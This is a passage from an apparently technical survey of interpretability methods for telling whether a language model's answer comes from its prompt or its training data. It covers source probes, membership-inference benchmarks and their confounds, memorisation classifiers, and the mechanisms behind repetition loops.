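These text classifiers were not given the answers, so they could not use a much stronger shortcut, which is to search the prompt for the answer. In AttriWiki, the prompt contains the answer in the context examples but not in the memory examples, so this search should separate the two almost perfectly. It would also work on SQuAD and WebQuestions, and on the conflict prompts, whose label depends on whether the model repeated the planted object, and it would do at least as well as the probe on all four.

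Brink and colleagues made three modified versions of SQuAD to test for shortcuts, using questions that the model could answer on its own. One version paired each question with a random paragraph. A "decoy" version, reported for Llama only, used an unrelated paragraph that contained the right answer. The last version kept the original paragraph, so the answer was in both the prompt and the model's memory. The table compares the weighted linear probe with two simple rules. A string search labels an answer "context" if the prompt contains it, and a familiarity rule labels an answer "memory" if the model can give it without the paragraph.

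| Test | Linear probe | String search | Familiarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki | Macro-F1 0.91 to 0.92 | Almost all correct | Almost all correct |
| Conflict prompts | Macro-F1 0.77 to 0.81 | Almost all correct | Little help, as the model has a stored answer every time |
| Known fact, random paragraph | 92% "memory" | Almost all "memory" | All "memory" |
| Known fact, decoy paragraph | 72.4% correct, where "memory" is the intended label | All "context" | All "memory" |
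| Known fact, original paragraph | 87.1% "context" | Almost all "context" | All "memory" |

The probe must detect more than repeated text, or it would have failed on the decoys. It still misclassified more than a quarter of them, and the version with a small neural network fell to 54.1%, close to chance. That version's extra flexibility gained it a point on AttriWiki, but seems to have mostly helped it detect repeated answers. Some of the apparent errors might be correct, because Brink and colleagues didn't check that the decoy paragraphs were irrelevant. A name in the paragraph could help a model produce an answer it had only partly memorized.

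Familiarity can't fully explain the results either. When the model knew the answer and the original paragraph also contained it, the familiarity rule would have labelled every case "memory", but the probe labelled most of them "context". The conflict prompts are also evidence against this rule, because the planted objects include familiar names such as Microsoft and Japan. Recognising the name would therefore not help much, although the difference in how common the subjects are might help.

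Every row of the table fits a third rule, under which the probe labels an answer "context" whenever the prompt contains a statement that supports it. A decoy paragraph contains the name but doesn't answer the question, while the original paragraph contains the name and answers the question. A probe that followed this rule would be performing corroborative attribution on hidden states, and these tests could not distinguish it from a probe that detects which source the model used. The two probes would give different labels only if the model recalled an answer that the prompt also supported.

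### When both sources have the answer

A probe would be most useful when the answer is in both the prompt and the training data, because a string search can't settle which one the model used. But nobody knows the right label in that case. The probe's 87.1% may mean that models usually copy when they can, as Brink and colleagues conclude, or that the probe outputs "context" whenever the prompt contains a good answer. If a user pastes in the Gettysburg Address and the model writes its first line, a label of "context" from this probe would be hard to check.

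In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare a model's hidden states with and without a document to detect whether the document was in the training data. They stress that this doesn't identify the source of a particular answer, because a model can be given a document that was in its training data, and a document that wasn't may still contain sentences close to ones that were.

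Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to use one source, and for direct changes to its hidden states. AttriWiki forces the model to use one source, but only by making the other unavailable. To get a true label when both are available, researchers would have to interfere with one of them inside the model while keeping the prompt the same, for instance by preventing the attention heads from reading the paragraph. But if the model still gave the same answer, that would show only that it can produce the answer without the paragraph, which can also be shown by removing the paragraph from the prompt and running the model again.

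### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also tested whether the probe's label helps predict mistakes. They used known facts with random paragraphs, where the model should rely on memory, and unknown facts with the original paragraphs, where it should rely on the prompt. They then compared error rates between cases where the probe's label matched the source that had the answer and cases where it didn't.

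The model made more errors when it answered from the wrong source. When it needed its memory but the probe predicted "context", errors rose by up to about 70%. When it needed the paragraph but the probe predicted "memory", they rose by about 30%. These are relative increases, so a 70% rise would turn 20 errors per hundred answers into 34. More errors were expected because the wrong source in this experiment didn't contain the answer; for example, a random paragraph about football wouldn't include the name of the author of *Dune*.

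It is more surprising that the increase wasn't larger, because an answer that really came from a random paragraph should almost always be wrong. If so, a 70% increase would imply that nearly 60% of the answers from memory were wrong too, even though the model had answered all these questions correctly without a paragraph. Either the probe labelled many answers from memory as "context", or the random paragraphs often disrupted recall.

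There is some evidence that irrelevant text disrupts recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Cheng and others put irrelevant text in front of questions that six models could answer. The models dropped their original answer in over 60% of cases. This also makes the 92% "memory" result for random paragraphs harder to interpret, because removing the answer from the prompt doesn't force the model to recall the fact properly.

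Answers from the right source can still be wrong. The model may pick the wrong name from the right paragraph, or recall something false from training. Tighidet and colleagues counted a model's stored answer as its knowledge even if it was false, because they were only studying where the answer came from. Automatic grading also adds some errors. When the question was whether some houses were bigger or smaller, Brink and colleagues' grader rejected "smaller" because the reference answer was "smaller houses".

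The label is therefore most useful to a company with a chatbot as a reason to check an answer. If a probe had flagged Air Canada's bereavement answer as coming from memory, someone could have compared it with the airline's written policy. The answer could still have been a misreading of that policy even if the probe had labeled it "context".

### What a memory signal contains

A probe that labels an answer "memory" doesn't show what in the hidden state led to that label. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two things that a hidden state can hold while a model recalls a fact: the request, meaning which fact the question asks for, and the content of the fact.

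They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, which continent various countries are in, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each question. They then took the difference between the states for two countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, and removed the parts that tracked the continents or a general choice between listed items. This left a direction that showed which country the question was about. They removed this direction from the hidden state at each layer in turn, and compared the damage to the answer with the damage from random changes of the same size.

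The direction identified the right country in every test question at every layer, but removing it did more damage than the random changes only from layer 28 on. The continent became readable more gradually. The hidden state was closer to the right continent than to the other country's continent in 70% of questions at layer 21, in 97% at layer 28 and in all of them from layer 33. Removing the continent information damaged the answer from layer 27 on.

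So information can be readable in a hidden state long before it measurably affects the answer. The AttriWiki probes take most of their weight from middle layers, where they could be detecting the request, a partly recalled fact or both. This is only a possibility, because layer numbers don't correspond closely between models.

If the probe reads the request, a form of the known-entity problem returns, because a question about a famous novel differs from one about an obscure village whether the model recalls the answer or copies it. Reading the content of the recalled fact would be closer to the goal, but a model might recall a fact and still copy the answer from the prompt, so the fact would be in the hidden state whichever source the answer came from. A reliable source probe would have to detect whether the recalled fact affected the output, which Wei and colleagues could measure only by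 changing the hidden state.

Wei and colleagues' study has no condition in which a document states the continent, so it can't show how recall and copying differ. In the nearest comparison, they used prompts with made-up facts, such as "Kenya has marker dax", and found a direction that controlled which of two supplied markers the model gave. They then removed this direction's overlap with the continents and the request, and tested what remained on continents the model had to recall. It had a stable effect in only one of nine combinations of model and answer format. This would fit with separate mechanisms for choosing supplied answers and recalled ones, and other studies do find attention heads that specialise in context or memory. But Wei and colleagues caution that a failed test of one direction doesn't prove a mechanism is missing. They also estimated their directions from very few examples,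 with only six countries for the continents.

All these experiments concern short factual answers, usually a single name. Brink and colleagues report that their method works poorly on text with no clear entity to probe. Most of the Gettysburg Address is text of that kind. A model's statement that Lincoln gave the speech contains an obvious entity to probe, but a recited phrase such as "our fathers brought forth" does not.

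## Internal signs of memorised text and of training exposure

A recited passage often contains no name to probe, so some researchers have looked for signs of memory in whole stretches of text. They test whether a text was in the model's training data, which is called membership inference, or whether the model is reciting the text now. These two questions are easy to confuse.

A model can have seen a text in training without its output coming from memory of that text. It may have seen a small-town newspaper's report of the Gettysburg ceremony once in training and be unable to reproduce a line of it. A model with the Gettysburg Address in its prompt has almost certainly seen the speech in training too, but may still be copying it from the prompt. A perfect test of exposure would give the speech the same label whether the model recited it from memory or copied it, because the training data is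 the same.

### Guessed and recalled passages

Dentan and colleagues studied recitation in three Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. They took passages of 64 tokens from The Pile and gave the model the first 32. They counted a passage as memorised if the model produced exactly the other 32 under greedy decoding. The non-memorised passages also came from The Pile, so every passage was in the training data, and a classifier can't separate the two classes by detecting exposure alone.

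Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on attention weights. For one head and one passage, these weights form a 64-by-64 grid that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one. If a passage repeats itself, the tokens of the second copy attend to the matching tokens of the first, which produces a diagonal line in the grid. Moving the repeat to another part of the passage moves the line but doesn't change its shape. Dentan and colleagues used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are widely used on images, because they are good at recognising a shape wherever it appears. They merged the heads in each layer into one grid by taking the largest or the average weight at each position.

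Dentan and colleagues used the CNNs to compare ways of sorting memorised text. An older scheme, from Prashanth and others in 2024, divides memorised passages into three classes: those with many copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and the rest. Non-memorised text is a fourth class. If a scheme reflects real differences in how the model's attention works, a CNN should learn its classes from the grids. Dentan and colleagues scored each of 54 schemes by the F1 of its worst class, so that one poorly recognised class would count against the whole scheme. The older scheme scored 64.7%, and its worst class was "the rest", the passages that the model had supposedly memorised from only a few copies.

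The best scheme scored 89.0% and has three classes:

- **Guessed:** the model memorised the passage, but much of the second half follows from the first, for example because it repeats it or continues a pattern.
- **Recalled:** the model memorised the passage and it doesn't meet the rule for guessing.
- **Not memorised:** the model failed to complete the passage exactly.

Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but this explains only part of the gap. On a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a perfect classifier 100%, the new scheme still gets about 84% and the older one about 53%. Most of the improvement came from no longer sorting passages by their number of copies. A scheme that kept the older rule for templates and put all other memorised text in one class scored 87.7%. Dentan and colleagues conclude that copies help a model memorise a passage, but that a licence with 1,000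 copies and one with 50 produce the same kind of attention.

They also traced which parts of the grids the CNNs relied on. For guessed passages in the 12-billion-parameter model, the lower layers mattered most, with a peak at layer 6, where diagonal lines linked the second half of the passage to the first. For recalled passages, the last layers mattered most, and the important weights lay just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. For non-memorised text, the middle layers mattered more.

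Researchers have good reasons not to count guessed text as recalled. If a model could have continued a numbered list without having seen it, then by the counterfactual definition the list's presence in the training data did not produce the output. Mixing the two can also lead to wrong conclusions about where memory is located in the model. A 2024 study by Stoehr and others linked memorisation to an attention head in the lower layers, but Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of its samples were computer code, which is easy to guess because its syntax is strict. They suspect that the head has more to do with guessing than with recall.

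The diagonal lines in guessed passages also suggest that the model partly copies this text from the prompt or from what it has just written. A three-way classifier that labelled all extractable text "training data" would therefore be wrong about some of it. But the rule classes a passage as guessed based on how much its two halves overlap, not on how the model produced it. A model may have memorised a song and still have its chorus classed as guessed, because the chorus occurs twice. As with the Gettysburg Address in the prompt, the model could have produced the text from either its training data or its context.

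The 89.0% score is a limited measure of how well one could detect recitation. It measures agreement with rules based on the text and on the model's output, and for the guessed class a search for overlapping text would agree with the rule by construction. Separating recalled from non-memorised passages is harder, and there the CNNs could be getting some help from the type of text, since licences and other boilerplate look different from ordinary prose. The tests also used equal numbers of each class, whereas Dentan and colleagues cite an estimate that language models memorise up to 1% of their training data. At 1%, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of non-memorised passages would raise about five false alarms for every memorised passage it could find.

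The CNNs also need all 64 tokens, including the 32 that the model is supposed to have recited, so they can detect a recitation only after it has happened. They use no information from the FFNs. Slonski's memorisation probe, covered later with the experiments on repetition, is also meant to detect recitation.

### Benchmarks for training exposure

Studies of exposure need two sets of texts, one that was in the training data (members) and one that was not (non-members). The sets should be alike in every other way, or a classifier can separate them by some other difference, such as mentions of more recent events in one set.

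Researchers often use two benchmarks to test whether a method can tell text a model was trained on (members) from text it wasn't (non-members). WikiMIA uses older Wikipedia text as members and newer text as non-members, assuming that a model can't have seen text written after its training data was collected. MIMIR takes its members from The Pile's training set and its non-members from The Pile's test set, with separate collections for Wikipedia, GitHub, medical papers and other sources.

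In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods on both benchmarks. The table gives the AUC of five of them on Pythia-1B, which was trained on The Pile.

| Method | How it works | WikiMIA | MIMIR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Treats text the model predicts well as a member | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| ReCaLL | Checks how the text's probability changes after a non-member prefix | 0.86 | 0.52 |
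| Fine-tuned score deviation | Trains the model a little more and compares its scores before and after | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| MIA-Tuner | Trains the model to say whether it has seen a text | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| memTrace | Reads hidden states and attention | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The first four methods do much better on WikiMIA than on MIMIR, where they are no better than guessing, although both columns use Wikipedia text and the same model. The methods are probably detecting the age of the text, which differs between WikiMIA's two halves but not between MIMIR's. If they were detecting training exposure, it would be odd for the model to show clear signs of it for one set of Wikipedia articles and none for another.

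Makhija and colleagues cite two published critiques that support this explanation. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025) found that "blind" baselines, which look only at the text and never run the model, did better than membership inference methods that run it. Maini and others (2024) argued that many apparent successes arise because members and non-members come from different time periods. Makhija and colleagues also attribute the strong results of the fine-tuning methods on WikiMIA to the benchmark's "distinct distributional properties".

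### Features from every layer

memTrace, the last method in the table, is the one that Makhija and colleagues introduce. It runs the model on a text and summarises what happens in every layer. For Pythia-1B this gives 2,085 numbers. About a third describe attention, such as how concentrated it is and how much each token attends to the one before. Almost as many describe how confident the model would be if it had to predict the next token from that layer. About a fifth describe how much the hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$ changes between layers:

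$$\left\lVert h_t^{(l+1)} - h_t^{(l)} \right\rVert_2$$

This last group assumes that a familiar text may need less processing, so its hidden states should change less from layer to layer. The rest cover properties such as the number of active neurons. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from labelled examples to use these numbers to predict whether a text was in the training data.

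Makhija and colleagues tested memTrace on seven models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and reported an average AUC of 0.85. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, it scored 0.65 on the smallest model and 0.86 to 0.90 on the others. It scored 0.67 to 0.78 on GitHub code, where members and non-members share many passages, and 0.91 to 0.99 on BookMIA, which contains long extracts from books. Outside GitHub, the most useful features concerned the model's confidence, which varied more from token to token in members than in non-members. Makhija and colleagues suggest this may be because the model recognises a familiar text at a few points. The middle layers gave the best results.

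MIMIR's two halves are supposed to be alike, so these scores look like much better evidence of exposure than any result on WikiMIA. But the highest score on Wikipedia, 0.90, is hard to explain because it came from LLaMA-7B. Meta trained that model on its own collection of public text, not on The Pile itself, so whether an article is in The Pile's training set or its test set should be a poor guide to whether LLaMA-7B has seen it. If memTrace detected exposure, it should have done worse on LLaMA-7B than on the Pythia models.

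The two halves probably differ in something other than exposure, either in the texts themselves or in how the experiment handled them. A blind classifier trained on the same texts would help test this, but Makhija and colleagues don't report one. The other methods' near-chance scores don't rule out such a difference, because a random forest with 2,085 features can pick up patterns that a single score misses.

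Another of their tests is relevant to the difference between exposure and recitation. They changed about 15% of the words in each text while roughly keeping its meaning, then ran the trained classifier on the altered texts. On Wikipedia texts with Pythia-1B, it recognised only 15% of the altered training texts as members. So the classifier depends heavily on exact wording, though the substituted words may also have made the texts look less natural.

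### Controlling what the model has seen

In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Tan, Luan and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, news reports and scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, then trained each model further on part of each collection. The texts used in this extra training became the members and the rest became the non-members. Both sets came from the same period, and the researchers knew exactly which texts each model had seen in the extra training. They call splitting texts at a model's cutoff date unreliable, and the papers they cite for that practice include the one that introduced WikiMIA.

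Their method, NART, cuts a text into pieces of 128 tokens and records the activations at the last token of each piece in every layer. A neural network then maps each set of activations to a point, and learns to put members near other members and away from non-members. For an example $a$, another example $p$ of the same class and an example $n$ of the other class, it minimises

$$L = \max\big(\mathrm{dist}(a,p) - \mathrm{dist}(a,n) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

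The loss is zero when $n$ is farther from $a$ than $p$ is by at least the margin $\alpha$. To classify a new piece, NART finds the closest of about 100 labelled examples and copies its label. A text counts as a member if at least half of its pieces do.

NART had AUCs of 0.965 to 0.999 on seven models. Tan and colleagues also tested a method based on the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, and it scored 0.48 to 0.53 on four models. They report that blind classifiers found no difference between the members and non-members in their own data, which makes their result considerably stronger than one based on WikiMIA.

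On LLaMA3-8B, activations from the first layer alone gave an AUC of 0.993 for Wikipedia articles and 0.989 for scientific papers, but 0.507 for news. Extra training changes the first layer too, so a signal there is possible, but it is surprising, and still unexplained, that the signal is almost perfect for two collections and absent for the third. After training on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, the classifier scored only 0.71 to 0.89 on news, depending on the model, which is lower than would be expected if it had learned a general sign of familiarity.

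NART still worked on texts that GPT-4o had paraphrased, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.997. This is almost the opposite of memTrace's result with altered wording. NART's result also shows why exposure and recitation need separate tests. A model can't recite a paraphrase it has never seen, so if NART detects exposure here, it must be detecting something broader than memory for wording.

Extra training on a few thousand texts also differs from original training on a vast corpus. Tan and colleagues trained their models on each collection three or four times, whereas a model typically meets a document only once in its original training. They therefore also tested NART on Pythia-12B, where the labels match the model, unlike with LLaMA-7B. The AUCs were 0.92 to 0.93 on documents from The Pile's training and test sets, and 0.93 to 0.97 on MIMIR. But when the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of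 non-members, NART caught just 19% to 20% of members from The Pile and 30% to 36% of those from MIMIR. AUC can be above 0.9 despite such low detection rates because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms in practice.

### Comparing hidden states with and without a document

memTrace and NART test whether a text is familiar. Yu and colleagues ask a question closer to source attribution: does a document change the model's internal state differently if it was in the training data? They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), after the psychological study of how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined.

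CRM runs the model twice on the same request. In one run the prompt includes a document, and in the other the space for the document is empty. At the last token, it records the hidden state in layer $\ell$ with the document, $h_\ell^c$, and without it, $h_\ell^0$. The difference between them has thousands of dimensions, so CRM reduces it to a single number:

$$s_\ell = \langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

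The angle brackets denote a dot product, which measures how far the difference extends along the direction $v_\ell$. Yu and colleagues set $v_\ell$ to the first principal component of the differences for 100 passages, the direction along which those differences vary most. Finding it requires no labels. For each of nine models, they kept between 10 and 23 layers and trained a logistic regression on the dot products from those layers to predict whether the document was a member.

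For example, one could ask a model to continue the Gettysburg Address, once with the text supplied and once without. If the model has memorised the speech, supplying the text might shift its hidden states differently than supplying an unfamiliar speech would.

The main test used 250 WikiMIA passages of 128 tokens, half of them from the training data. CRM had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95, averaging 0.84, while methods based on the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. The full version of CRM also included two measures of how much the document changed the model's output, but leaving them out made almost no difference, so the signal was in the hidden states.

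A probe on the final hidden state for the document alone averaged 0.76, and it did better than CRM on both Llama models. For those models, at least, much of the difference between the two classes can be detected without comparing two runs to see what the document changes.

Yu and colleagues report two different AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.778 in their main results and 0.957 in later comparisons, for what appears to be the same method and benchmark. The number of layers doesn't explain the gap, since the lower score came from 12 layers and one report of the higher score used 11.

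### The noise and patching tests

To find out which layers carry the signal, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states at every token position:

$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,\sigma(h)\,z$$

Here $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma(h)$ is the usual spread of the layer's activations, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. They then measured how much CRM's AUC fell.

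Adding noise to layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.65, but adding it to layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, that model's best single layer, had almost no effect. Yu and colleagues suggested that Llama spreads the signal over several layers, so damaging one doesn't matter. Disturbing Llama's layers 25 to 31 together lowered the AUC by 0.021, and disturbing layers 14 to 22 of Mistral-7B lowered it by 0.045.

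These drops are small compared with those from the control condition. Noise in roughly the first eight layers lowered the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models, which is not surprising, because every later layer depends on them. The large drop in Qwen is hard to distinguish from this general damage, because its early peak, which Yu and colleagues placed at layers 4 to 8, largely overlaps with the control layers. Noise in Qwen's later peak, layers 19 to 23, lowered the AUC by only about 0.03 to 0.05.

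Yu and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. They replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without the document, which changed the AUC by less than 0.01. They explain that later layers can rebuild the missing information because the document's other tokens are still available to the attention heads. That is plausible, but it means the patching test didn't locate the signal.

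Both tests also measure damage to the classifier's score rather than to the model's answer. They can therefore show that information about the two classes of document passes through certain layers, but not that the model used its memory of a document to write anything.

Yu and colleagues state that CRM does not certify the source of an individual output. This limitation follows from its design. CRM uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and their prototype auditing tool computes its score before the model generates any text. Two answers to the same prompt, one copied from the document and one recalled from training, would therefore have the same score.

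The direction $v_\ell$ may not represent memory either. Yu and colleagues looked for the words it would make more likely in the output. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, these included "Unfortunately", "regret" and "sorry", which they take as a sign of uncertainty about the source. But in one of the two runs, the space for the document is empty, so the direction could also reflect the model being about to output an apology for the missing document.

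### Dates, labels and reused samples

The larger doubt about CRM is that it may be detecting the age of the text instead of training exposure, as the other methods seem to do on WikiMIA. Yu and colleagues describe the benchmark's members as Wikipedia text from before 20 March 2017 and its non-members as text from after 1 February 2018.

The dates raise a second problem. All nine models came out in 2024, and their developers are very unlikely to have stopped collecting Wikipedia text in early 2018. Unless the non-members are much more recent than that cutoff, many of them were probably in the training data too. The labels would then separate older text from newer text, but would not reliably show which text the models had seen.

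Yu and colleagues controlled for topic by pairing each member with the most similar non-member. When they retested three models this way, the AUCs were 0.73 to 0.92, close to the results without matching. On Mistral-7B, the AUC for a version of CRM that measured only the size of the change in hidden state fell from 0.93 to 0.58, so it had mostly been detecting topic. The version that used the direction of the change had no such drop. But texts matched by topic can still differ in date. An article on the 2014 football World Cup and one on the 2022 World Cup have much the same topic, and a model could still tell them apart by the players' names.

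On MIMIR, CRM's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance level. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR being the benchmark with a confound, because its members come from The Pile and its non-members from Wikipedia and patents. But elsewhere in the paper they describe both halves as Wikipedia articles with comparable distributions. This second description is consistent with Makhija and colleagues' account that both halves of each collection come from The Pile, one from its training set and one from its test set.

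The explanation also seems backwards. A difference in origin would normally make classification easier, because a classifier could learn to recognise patents instead of training exposure. The two halves of WikiMIA differ in a way that a classifier can exploit, and MIMIR removes most of that difference. We would therefore expect CRM to collapse on MIMIR if it had been detecting dates.

It is not proof, though, because the MIMIR labels don't fit the models in this test either. Yu and colleagues used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models rather than models trained on The Pile's training set. All three may have been trained on the Wikipedia articles in both halves of MIMIR, in which case even a perfect detector of exposure would score 0.5. A fair test would run CRM on a Pythia model, because Pythia models were trained on The Pile's training set.

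CRM also did well on BookMIA, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. BookMIA's members are extracts from books in Books3, a collection that developers have used as training data, and its non-members are extracts from other books. These results don't settle whether CRM detects training exposure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the other books may have been in different training collections, and the two groups of books could differ in many ways besides exposure.

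The last problem is that Yu and colleagues tested the classifier on 250 passages that included the 100 they had used to choose the direction $v_\ell$. This overlap probably matters little for the main results, since the direction didn't depend on the labels. It matters more for a second version of CRM, which used the labels to find the direction from the average non-member to the average member and scored 0.97 to 0.98 on three models.

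A simple calculation shows how much reuse could inflate such a score. Suppose that the hidden states contained no information about membership. The averages of the two groups would still differ by chance, and with thousands of dimensions, the direction between them could separate the 100 passages perfectly. These make up 40% of the 250. If one picks a member and a non-member at random, the probability that at least one of them was among the 100 is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and the direction would rank nearly all such pairs correctly. It would get half of the remaining pairs right by luck, so

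$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx 0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2} = 0.82$$

This is an extreme case, because real hidden states vary in far fewer independent ways than they have dimensions, so the true inflation is probably smaller. But Yu and colleagues' check would not have revealed it. They shuffled the membership labels ten times and the AUC fell to about 0.5, as it should, but they kept the original features instead of choosing a new direction for each shuffle. Choosing the direction from one set of passages and testing it on another would remove the inflation, and doing this on the models that Tan and colleagues trained would also deal with the dates.

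## Internal signs of a repetition loop

Text-matching rules already detect verbatim loops, so hidden states are useful mainly if they can be used to identify what produces each copy or to predict a loop before it starts. Induction heads are the obvious place to look for signs of copying, but they also copy from documents pasted into the prompt.

### How an induction head continues a pattern

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) illustrates induction heads with the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", in which the next token should be "c". The standard account has two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the second and third "c" are marked as following an "e". Then, at the final "e", the induction head computes a query that matches this mark, gives most of its attention to those two positions and copies "c" from them, which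 raises the probability of "c" as the next token.

Hiraoka and Inui also describe self-finding heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token (in this example, the other two "e" tokens) rather than to the tokens that followed those copies.

Once the model has written "c", the same process gives "d", then "e", and so on. Each cycle adds another position for the head to copy from, and a rough calculation shows how this strengthens the loop. Suppose that the context contains $k$ copies of an $n$-token sequence and $m$ other tokens, and that the head gives the right token in each copy $w$ times as much attention as any other token. The share of its attention on the right tokens is then

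$$\frac{kw}{kw + k(n-1) + m}$$

With $n = 10$, $m = 200$ and $w = 100$, this share is 32% after one copy, 48% after two and 67% after five, and it approaches 92% as the loop continues. More attention makes the model more likely to repeat the token, and each repeat adds to the attention in the next cycle. Real attention heads don't weight every copy equally, and the rest of the network also affects the prediction, but the probabilities Chen and Wang measured rose in the same way.

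Hidden states also become repetitive. *Circular Reasoning* examined loops in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It compared the hidden states for the same tokens, such as a blank line followed by "But", from one cycle to the next. In late cycles, their cosine similarity (a measure of how close two vectors are in direction) was nearly 1, and the distance between them was close to zero. The model gave most of its attention to the first few tokens of the text and the latest 128, so once repeats filled those 128 tokens, it had little other nearby text to attend to.

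### Neurons that respond to repetition

Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons in the FFNs that become more active when a model repeats itself, where a neuron is one of the numbers that come out of the FFN's nonlinear function. They used four models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 generated texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They set the onset of repetition at the point where the repeated sequence appeared for the second time, and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before and after it:

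$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\text{before}}$$

A small number of neurons had much larger differences than the rest, and the activation of those with the largest differences kept rising as the repetition continued. Hiraoka and Inui call these repetition neurons. Most were in the last layer, and a smaller group was in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect a repeated pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model copy it.

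To test whether these neurons cause repetition, researchers set the neurons' activations to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new looping texts. This reduced the number of texts that repeated by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and did more than switching off random neurons. Most of the texts still looped, so these neurons are at most part of the cause. Adding 1.0 to their activations in normal texts produced more loops than doing the same to random neurons, although that also produced many loops.

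In one of these texts, about sink drains, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons may therefore promote copying earlier text in general. If so, they might also be active when a model copies Lincoln's words from a document in the prompt, which would make them unreliable for distinguishing a model repeating its own text from one copying the prompt.

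The relationship between repetition neurons and induction heads varied between models. In Gemma-2B, both were concentrated in the same two regions, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. The Pythia and Llama models showed no strong alignment between the two, though some of the repetition neurons in their earlier layers coincided with self-finding heads.

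### Switching off heads and neurons

Components in the same layers don't necessarily work together. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) switched off repetition neurons and induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, separately and together. They wanted to reduce repetition without damaging in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

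They tested this ability with five simple tasks. In one, the prompt contained ten sequences of letters, labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern like "X H X H" and "Bar" if they didn't, and the model had to label an eleventh. The table shows how many percentage points the model's error rate on the patterned sequences rose, and the effect on 100 texts that had originally contained loops.

| Switched off | Fall in correct labels for patterned inputs | Effect on loops |
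|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 points | Fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40% fewer |
| The top 3% of induction heads | 53 to 77 points | Sharp drop |

Switching off the middle neurons gave the best trade-off between reducing repetition and preserving translation quality. It lowered the BLEU score, which measures translation quality from 0 to 100, by less than one point, while switching off the late neurons lowered it by about 4 to 12 points. The result for induction heads is harder to interpret because switching off random heads also reduced repetition somewhat, and switching off more than 3% of the induction heads made some of the repetition return.

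The drops in the table also partly reflect a change in which label the model preferred. Without its induction heads, the model labelled more of the unpatterned inputs correctly on all five tasks, as it would if it had started to answer "Bar" more often.

When Doan and colleagues switched off the induction heads and the late neurons together, correct labels for patterned inputs fell by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They conclude that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons, which make the model repeat it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give much the same account in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of how models are driven to produce excessive output.

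The combined result doesn't establish this order. If the heads worked only through the neurons, switching off all the relevant heads should do as much damage as switching off the heads and neurons together. The extra damage from switching off both could mean that some induction heads were still working, or that the heads and neurons contribute partly in parallel. Measuring how the neurons' activations change when the heads are off would be a more direct test.

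The late neurons were needed for tasks in which all the patterns were in the prompt, even though Hiraoka and Inui's method had identified them from loops that the model generated itself. High activity in these neurons is therefore a sign that the context contains a pattern, whether the user or the model wrote it. To tell which of them wrote it, a source classifier would also need to know which tokens came from the prompt, which the software running the model can easily record.

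### Natural and induced loops

A model can produce the same loop with different internal signals. Mahaut and Franzon tested this by making a model produce the same loop from two different prompts. They took 16,000 sentences from The Pile, cut each to its first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue it for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The model fell into repetition in 82% of cases.

The researchers made two prompts from each of these loops. The natural prompt was the original opening, plus anything the model wrote before the first cycle. The induced prompt was only the repeated sequence, written twice. One sequence was a sentence about ruthenium complexes being better catalysts than iridium ones. Both prompts in a pair led to the same cycle, so differences in the model's internal signals couldn't come from differences in the words it produced.

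Mahaut and Franzon first measured the probability of each repeated token and the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. In natural loops, probability was high and entropy low from the first cycles. In induced loops, the model was much less confident at first, but its entropy dropped quickly after the second cycle. By the later cycles, it was highly confident in both kinds of loop.

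How the prompts were built explains at least some of the early difference. The natural openings were selected because they led the model to produce the repeated sequence, so every token in that sequence was already the model's top prediction. The induced prompt removes the opening that made the sequence likely. Its first measurement is also for a single copy, before there is any repetition to follow.

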